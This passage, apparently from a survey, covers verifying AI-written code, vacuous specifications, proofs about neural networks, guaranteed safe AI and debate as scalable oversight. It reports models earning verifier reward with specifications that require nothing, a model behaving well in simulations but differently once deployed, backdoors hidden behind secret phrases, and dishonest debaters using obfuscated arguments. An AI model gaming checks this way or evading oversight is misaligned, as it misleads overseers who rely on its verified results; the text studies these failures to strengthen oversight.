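Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for every problem. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792. The result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, because the agents worked in Lean and could revise their proofs many times, but it does show that proof no longer limits work on programs of this size.

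But most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines, and some statements about short programs are still hard to prove. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) generated new statements about Rust programs. These statements include all the details of fixed-size numbers and possible failures. A system that had settled almost everything in the older benchmarks proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 of them, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The generation method also produces some statements that are meant to be false, so the system probably could not have proved them all.

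Larger projects still need people. A June 2026 talk from Lean describes how Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the part of the programming language Move that controls access to data. They produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine parts, and Sergey supplied the new proof strategies.

### Accepted, bound and faithful

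A proof is only as informative as the specification it refers to. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three things that people may mean when they call a program verified:

- Acceptance: the verifier found no error in the proof.
- Binding: the program's postcondition refers to the specification.
- Fidelity: the specification captures what the user wanted.

Their example is the program that finds the largest number in a list. Suppose a specification file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`, and a separate file holds the program. Someone carelessly defines `MaxCorrect` as "the result is at least 0". A program that always returns 0 meets this condition, so the verifier accepts it, although the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. The possible combinations look like this:

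| Postcondition of the program | Result for [5, 3, 7] | Accepted | Bound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined as "at least 0" | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined as "the largest number in the list" | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The largest number in the list", written out without the name | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |

The careless definition can also make the verifier reject a correct program. For the list [−4, −2], the right answer is −2, but the definition requires a result of at least 0. One bad specification can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives, even when the proof checker works correctly.

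### Proofs that establish very little

Vempaty and colleagues measured how far acceptance and binding can diverge by reproducing a pipeline that another group published in 2025. In it, a language model writes Dafny code, and a compiler translates the code into Python once Dafny has verified it. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 solutions to HumanEval problems. Only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had a postcondition that referred to the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition at all. On two other problem sets, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the solutions, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted solutions were bound.

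For solutions without a postcondition, Dafny's proofs had little content. Dafny proved properties such as termination, but not that the program did its task. Most of the programs did work, and 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's original tests.

Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance as a measure, not the pipeline, because the example in the pipeline's prompt had no postcondition and the model may have copied its form. They tested one model family and did not separate the effect of the prompt from other causes. Their check for binding also looks only for the specification's name, so it would fail the good postcondition in the last row of the table and pass a condition that names the specification but is always true. These limits matter most for the 3.4% of accepted HumanEval solutions that had a postcondition but didn't name the specification. They don't change the finding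 that 94.7% had no postcondition.

The same researchers then tried their own pipeline, which rejects any component whose postcondition isn't bound. Of 1,080 fully verified solutions to a set of basic Rust problems, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications, faults in the translation to Rust, or faults in the tests could have caused these failures. Test suites have been unreliable enough that some of these programs may be correct.

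A second check examined the specifications more directly, using the 1,316 LeetCode solutions that were verified and also passed the tests. It compared each precondition with the official one and tested whether the postcondition accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 (40.7%) passed everything, so the specification the model had written was usually inadequate even when the program was right.

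This matters a great deal if acceptance is the reward in training. A policy that writes both the specification and the program can earn the reward by writing a specification that requires nothing of the program. This shortcut works on every task, as did the most harmful exploits in the experiments on noisy rewards. The obvious defence is to have a different person or agent write the specification first. The system that generated the 2,000 hard statements does this, with one agent writing each statement and another trying to prove it. *AxDafny* instead rejects missing or trivially true postconditions and uses a language model to look for other tricks.

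Setting the specification in advance prevents a model from weakening it, but the specification may already be too weak. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Models gave trivial solutions where the specification allowed them.

### Turning intent into specifications

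Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that specifications are now the bottleneck in making AI-written software reliable. Models write plausible code faster than people can review it, and program verifiers have matured over decades, but a verifier can't check code until someone specifies what the code should do. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another may want [1, 3, 4], with every copy of the repeated number removed, and a proof can't establish which result the user intended.

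The VeriContest results support this argument more strongly than they did in May, when models were much worse at proofs than at specifications. The 48.31% for specifications dates from May, and newer models may well do better. But more computing time won't solve the problem as it did for proofs. A model can use a checker to find out whether a proof is finished, but no equivalent exists for a specification, because only the user knows what they meant.

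Lahiri doesn't think every program needs a complete specification. The lightest specification is a few examples of inputs and outputs, followed by assertions that the program checks as it runs, and then logical conditions that a verifier proves in advance. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a compiler can generate the program from them. One system used such a language to produce verified parsers for 20 network formats from the written standards.

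Whatever its form, a specification needs checking, and examples can do part of the job. Let $T$ be a set of inputs $i$ paired with correct outputs $o$. A specification $S$ is sound on $T$ if it accepts every correct pair, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs $o'$ that it rejects:

$$\text{soundness: } S(i, o) \text{ for all } (i, o) \in T, \qquad \text{completeness: } \frac{\#\{(i, o') : \neg S(i, o')\}}{\#\{(i, o')\}}.$$

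On the list [5, 3, 7], the condition "at least 0" accepts the correct output 7 but also the altered output 0, so it is too weak. It is also unsound, because on the list [−4, −2] it rejects the correct output −2. Both checks can run before anyone has written the program.

Automatic checking can catch errors that experts miss. Reviewers had labelled one Dafny specification "strong". It described a program that finds the elements two lists share, and it required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always meets these conditions, because the specification didn't also require the result to include every shared element. Across the full set, the automatic check found three wrong labels and two specifications that contradicted their purpose because of copying errors.

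The method works well only if the altered outputs resemble mistakes that programs really make. Conditions involving "for all" or recursive definitions can also be hard to evaluate, even on a single example. Serbanuta and colleagues had this difficulty when they checked their translated specifications against VeriContest's test suites, which could settle 658 of the 1,007. An AI agent compared another 169 with the originals one by one, along with a sample of 40 from a further 178, and found no errors in those it compared.

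Proof attempts give a different kind of evidence, but as with mathematical statements, they reveal only specifications that demand too much, such as the VERINA statement without its precondition.

The user is the remaining source of evidence. The TiCoder system has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the user to choose the right output. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. Lahiri acknowledges that much real software has changing state, runs concurrent processes and must fit in with existing code, and nobody yet knows how to specify all of that conveniently.

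### The verified zlib

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura makes the optimistic case that the obstacle to verified software was always the effort of writing proofs, and that AI is removing it. He proposes rebuilding the most widely used software in layers, starting with cryptography and core libraries, so that later projects can build on the existing proofs. He accepts that specification then becomes the central engineering task, and he suggests a way to make it easier. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, and an AI system can prove that the two always give the same results.

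His main evidence is zlib, a compression library in very wide use. With minimal human guidance, Claude converted it to Lean, ran the library's existing tests successfully and proved properties of the result. The main theorem says that for any data $x$ smaller than one gibibyte and any compression level $\ell$,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x, \ell)) = x.$$

The size limit came from how Claude built the proof, and a later version lets the caller set the limit.

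This is an impressive theorem about useful software, but it only partly specifies what the software should do. Two programs that copy their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation, so the equation doesn't establish that the compressed data is smaller or that other zlib programs can read it. The evidence for those properties comes from the test suite. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", in contrast to tests. That is true if the specification is fixed and faithful, but Vempaty and colleagues' results show how much depends on those two conditions.

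A researcher later fuzzed the Lean version and found two bugs. One was in unverified code that reads archive files, and it let a malicious file exhaust the computer's memory. The other was a heap buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in the runtime that compiled Lean programs depend on. Neither contradicts the theorem, and some programmers objected that it was misleading to present them as bugs in a verified program. But an attacker can exploit any part of the software that a user runs. This is why extending seL4's proof to machine code was valuable, and why de Moura's plan depends on verifying the neighbouring layers too.

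### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen advertises its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified. On 5 February 2026, the audit firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. In one, a counter could silently return to zero, so that the software reused a value meant for a single message and could expose what it had encrypted. Cryspen replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". It said one of the reported faults was in a fallback routine and another was in an unverified wrapper.

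Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen, answers with three errors in the verified part. All concern ML-KEM, a standard for encryption that is meant to resist quantum computers. One is a wrong constant in the specification of a step that expands a compressed number $y$ of $d$ bits. The standard requires

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor,$$

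but the specification added 1,664 where the formula has $2^{d-1}$. With $d = 1$ and $y = 0$, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. A second error left a necessary conversion out of the specification for encryption. The third was a false lemma, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit.

A working verifier should have rejected the false lemma and detected the mismatch between the program and its specification. According to Symbolic Software, the verifier never checked for either error, because the project's default settings made it accept several files without verification and no automated build ever turned the checks on. The project's documentation still listed these files as fully verified.

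This is one side's version of a bitter dispute, in which Cryspen had blocked Symbolic Software's account and accused the firm of bad faith. But the arithmetic is easy to confirm, and the firm quotes the code and settings it relies on. None of the three errors shows a fault in the program that users run, and for the first two Symbolic Software says outright that the program is right and the specification is wrong. Cryspen's statement may therefore be true of the code, but the errors undermine the claim that anyone had proved that code correct. If the checks had run, a program that follows the standard would have failed them.

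## Proofs about AI systems themselves

A proof about software that an AI system wrote establishes nothing about the system itself. Claude's compression library comes with a theorem that covers almost any input, but the theorem's specification concerns only the library, so Claude's next program might still be wrong or malicious.

A proof about Claude would need a formal statement of what Claude should do in every possible conversation. Nobody has written such a statement for "be honest" or "cause no harm". Researchers have proved narrower statements about much smaller networks, for example that a slight change to an input can't change the output, or that a network gets at least a certain share of answers right. A more ambitious proposal would specify which effects on the world are acceptable.

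### Bounding a two-unit network

Neural networks consist of layers of simple units. A common type, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Verifying a network means proving something about its output for every input in some range.

Take a network with one input $x$, two ReLU units and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x/2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

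Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1 and the specification is $y \le 1.2$. A verifier can compute bounds for the whole interval at once instead of testing values of $x$ one at a time. The first unit must lie between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. Over these ranges, the output is largest when $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, and smallest when $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 0.5, so $-0.5 \le y \le 1$. This proves that the specification holds for every $x$ in the interval.

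The bound is looser than necessary. $h_1$ can't be 1 while $h_2$ is 0, because both depend on the same $x$. The output $y$ is 0 for negative inputs and $x/2$ for positive ones, so it lies between 0 and 0.5. If the specification were $y \le 0.6$, the network would meet it, but the interval calculation couldn't show that. This kind of verifier produces false negatives but, apart from bugs and rounding errors, no false positives.

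Adding layers makes the problem worse, because each step of the calculation discards information about how the units' values are related. If $y$ feeds into an identical pair of units, whose output feeds into another pair, and so on, each stage halves the true range, but the calculation returns −0.5 to 1 every time. After two stages the bound is six times as wide as the true range, and after ten it is about 1,500 times as wide.

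Splitting the problem into cases recovers that information. Both units are off when $x$ is negative and on when it is positive. In each case the network's output is a straight line, which is easy to bound exactly. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units, so an exact check can quickly become impractical.

According to Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, most work on verifying networks has concerned local robustness. A typical result fixes one photograph $x_0$ and shows that changing every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can't change the network's label:

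$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0).$$

This specification is easy to write because it doesn't mention what the photograph shows. For the same reason, a network that labels a stop sign as a mailbox can satisfy it. The specification also covers only near-copies of one image. The online overview *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit for such proofs at around a million neurons in specialised cases, but that figure is at best a rough guide.

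### Proving how often a model is right

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The task is easy to specify, since everyone agrees which number is largest. They wanted to prove that a model's accuracy, averaged over all inputs, is at least some number $b$.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number from a model's weights, together with a general argument that, for any model with a given architecture, this number never exceeds that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one model, which gives $b$. The number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

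The most obvious proof is to run the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. That works for four small numbers, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. To find shorter proofs, the researchers used mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Their models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. Using part of this explanation, the researchers proved that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers. Using more of the explanation made the proofs even shorter.

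| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also simplify the calculations inside the model | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points.

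The guarantee weakens for much the same reason as in the two-unit network. The table of numbers that determines attention follows a single pattern almost perfectly, so replacing it with that pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each one separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

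Explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter bounds, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. This would let interpretability researchers check their claims automatically, though only for behaviour that someone can define formally. So far the evidence comes from one-layer models on a toy task, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into those models.

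### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, drew a pessimistic lesson from it. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because a proof must allow for every way in which the parts might interact, including interactions that don't matter. Proving that something has no hidden structure is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it to be true.

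Hilton's alternative is a heuristic explanation, in which one assumes there is no structure until someone points some out. For example, one would estimate the sum of twenty unknown digits as 90 by assuming each averages 4.5. Learning that the first two are 9 and 8 raises the estimate to 98, and learning all twenty makes it exact. ARC applied this approach to the model that finds the largest of four numbers, and the estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

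To measure how good such an explanation is, ARC adds up how much remains surprising. Hilton's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 input combinations had an even chance of giving "false", so the result is worth 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, costs one bit and leaves

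$$1 + 256 \log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 107 \text{ bits}.$$

One half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of the two is always true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but in general it doesn't have to be.

A heuristic explanation does not provide certainty. This matters most when someone has deliberately hidden structure in a network, such as a backdoor that a secret phrase triggers, because assuming no structure by default would then give the wrong answer. Hilton expects researchers will have to build the explanation while the model trains, partly to catch backdoors. ARC was still designing algorithms to do this when it published the post.

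### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it may be easier to model an AI system's surroundings than to understand the system itself, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. A checker could then examine each proposed action before the system carries it out, even if nobody understands how the system chose it.

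The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification, according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it fails to. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate genetic sequences to disease, the specification would limit the risk of harm, and the verifier would have to approve each sequence before the machine made it.

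The guarantee holds only as far as the world model does. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If each step has a 0.1% probability of error, the probability of no errors is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. This is partly why they suggest authorising a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

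### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars guaranteed only that the code would run as designed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect code would not reduce the rest.

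Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The simulation of a human body would also lack starting data. By 2024, scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly points out that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

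One commenter called Dickson's objection a straw man, because the proposal includes synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose this, but elsewhere they propose bounding the risk of harmful use for any given sequence, and the objection applies to that version. The narrower version seems feasible, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

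Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model needn't be precise. It can allow a range of behaviour, and the system must then be safe across all of it, as an engineer might design a bridge for any load up to a maximum. They add that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

This works better for bridges than for people. No message is provably harmless if the model of a chatbot's user allows any reaction to any message, and someone has to justify any reactions the model rules out. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* as an approach for AI systems that might exploit human psychology and so be unsafe to talk to directly. A commenter asked how anyone would model human psychology cautiously enough, and how much valuable work would remain if such systems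 were instead limited to tasks with formal checks. Both are fair questions, and the second matters commercially because a company that accepted such limits would be competing with others that didn't.

### Objections to the specification

"Harm" is vague, and whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life. Dickson adds that even a real photograph can mislead out of context, so a specification against misinformation can't just require true statements. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and warn that an easily measured proxy for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it.

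Their best reply is to specify the behaviour of a whole system instead of each part. Nobody can formally define what counts as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anything" is much easier to state. They also suggest having AI systems find cases where two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can choose between them. They rightly point out that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should aim for, but a vague aim does more damage when people treat the result as a guarantee.

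### Objections to the verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal testing near the bottom and proofs that people can read at the top. They count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees, and they expected AI to do much of the work that such proofs need. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications until it was already superintelligent. Software proofs now take far less work to produce, as both sides expected, but there has been no comparable progress on formal models of human beings.

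For systems that contain neural networks, one option is to train a second network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function $V$, which works like a measure of energy. If a controller moves a power grid from state $x$ to state $f(x)$, and

$$V(f(x)) < V(x)$$

everywhere except at the desired state, the controller always pushes the grid towards stability (given some technical conditions). The network that proposes $V$ can be unreliable, because a separate checker confirms the inequality.

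Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer can't easily confirm that every chip in a DNA synthesiser matches the design in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This could help with a machine in a laboratory, but manufacturers and AI companies would have to build the hardware and open it to inspection.

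### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple directed it from its launch. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

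The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so paying a team to train specialised ones no longer made sense. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into software tools for modelling and proof. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications, because companies had made powerful AI openly available sooner than the programme had assumed.

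Ammann now runs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and it will end in late 2027. Its main application is cybersecurity, where it provides £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. One project is about containing AI agents, and another protects code on Android devices. An earlier American military programme is a good precedent for this work. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter.

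ARIA still hopes to extend its tools to energy grids and medical devices, but for now most of its money for applications goes to proofs about software and hardware, where specifications are easiest to write. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. A verified firewall could limit what a misaligned model can reach, but it wouldn't reduce the misalignment.

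### Coverage where nobody has a proof

Developers of self-driving cars can't prove that a car will never crash, so they test it, which is slow if they rely on mileage alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles takes about three million miles without a failure, all in conditions like those the car will meet later. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles without a driver stepping in shows that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure.

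Coverage-driven verification spreads the tests more deliberately. Engineers testing a self-driving car list the ways situations differ, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers. They then simulate situations and record how often they have tested each combination and how often the car failed. An engineer whose company sells tools for this has proposed using the same method on AI agents. The list might include what could lead the agent to misbehave, its job and how serious the consequences are. With six such features and five values for each, there are 15,625 full combinations, but only 375 pairs of values from different features. Testers would cover the pairs first, choose everything else at random, and look more closely wherever failures cluster.

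The engineer presents this as an argument by analogy, with no experimental results, and has a commercial interest in the method. Still, a map of what testers have and haven't tried would be more informative than a single average score. But the map can't include a feature that nobody thought to list, and someone or something still has to judge whether the agent behaved well in each simulation. The failure rates also depend on situations arising more or less by chance, whereas an attacker would look for the worst one. A model that can tell a simulation from real work might behave well in every combination on the map but differently once deployed.

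## Scalable oversight: supervising work that is hard to check

Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers work only where someone can write the check in advance. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a person, or a weaker but trusted model, supervise work they could not reliably judge unaided. These methods create a signal for tasks that lack one, usually by making the supervisor's job easier. For example, a second AI system might point out the weakest step in an argument so that the supervisor need only judge that step. The textbook chapter *8.1 Oversight* describes the aim as accurate feedback even on tasks too complex for the best human experts.

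### Checking the question while a machine checks the answer

Proof checking is the clearest case of supervising work that is hard to check. In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) points out that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to audit, but its statement is short. If both are written in Lean, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. For Anthropic's 13-million-line proof, this saves nearly all the work.

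A task has this structure if someone can specify success exactly, in far less space than the work takes up, and a machine can check the work against that specification. Proving many theorems qualifies, and so does writing a fast program that must always agree with a slow, simple one. Proving the Hodge conjecture is a borderline case because its formal statement rests on thousands of lines of definitions. Writing a research plan or giving medical advice doesn't qualify, because nobody can write down precisely what makes the plan or advice good.

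Miranda is more optimistic and suspects that mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, including love. Even if so, people would still have to find the right mathematical statement, and nobody has yet found one for "harm". Miranda accepts that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that someone who only skims the statement isn't supervising the work.

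### How a debate works

For questions without a formal statement, the best-studied proposal is debate, from *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, compete under these rules:

1. Both see the question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
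4. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty.

The debates are for training. Afterwards a user can simply ask the model for its answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing before a judge about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places. If both debaters are skilled, each picks the strongest available reply, so the one line of argument the judge sees is evidence about all the lines they could have taken.

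Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question for each kind of task. In their small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

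### Why a short debate could settle a long question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. Replace the human judge with a fast program $H$. Used alone, $H$ can answer only easy questions. If a model may propose an answer $x$ for $H$ to check, the pair can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Adding an opponent who may reply with any $y$ extends the range again, to questions of the form

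$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

meaning that Alice has some statement to which Bob has no good reply. Each further exchange adds another layer. If the number of exchanges can grow in step with the size of the question (as a polynomial), perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

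For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must split her count, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The two figures have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks 9 to 16, and she splits again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. After two more splits, she is left claiming that either 15 or 16 is prime, which the judge can refute by division. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the numbers up to $2^{100}$ would take about 100 rounds.

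But Bob has to know which half of the count is false, and no real model could check every number in a range that large to find out. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it merely "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise models on any problem in PSPACE, and argues that the theory should centre on learning.

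### Obfuscated arguments

The gap between ideal and real debaters mattered in practice. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and human judges. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For instance, they introduced cross-examination to counter ambiguity, letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the mistake.

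A slightly adapted version of their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, picks some number $X$ below its square root, and argues that it has no factor up to $X$ and none between $X$ and the square root. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to find the factors. An honest debater who can't do this can say only that the argument contains an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest proof.

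Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a relevant sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected several false ones to argue from.

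If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking a random step finds the flaw one time in a thousand. They concluded that one can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few errors, and they believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

### Writing out every step

One way around the problem is doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), in which Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, instead of splitting claims into smaller claims. Bob works through the same steps and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a legal contract, a human rater might read only a few sentences, however long the contract was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater needs only a manageable (polynomial) amount of computation, even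 against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

The drawback is that Alice has to produce the entire argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Similarly, an expert may recognise a faulty design at a glance, but explaining the judgement to a layperson step by step could take far too long.

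### Estimating instead of refuting

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but gives Bob an easier job. As Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), each round has three moves:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or right. That sub-claim becomes the next one to debate.

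In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his earlier one, and in the last round the judge decides the remaining claim directly. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses if she got it wrong. The stakes more than double each round, so a correct prediction late in the debate outweighs all her earlier gains and losses combined.

In the factoring example, Bob no longer has to find the false claim. He can say that each claim has a 50% chance of being true and that they can't both be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she guesses the direction of his error correctly only half the time, and her expected reward is about zero. She does better by arguing honestly, which can earn her a positive reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bob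 can do this with computation comparable to Alice's.

This only works under a condition called stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't overturn the main claim. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps and fails if any one of them does. If Bob calls each step 99% likely and the errors are independent, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right, so Alice would lose even though her argument is valid. She needs an argument that rests on separate pieces of evidence, so that it still holds if a few of them fail. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. The July 2026 version fixes this.

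In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The original problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change how serious people think the problem is. It is still unknown how often real questions have stable arguments.

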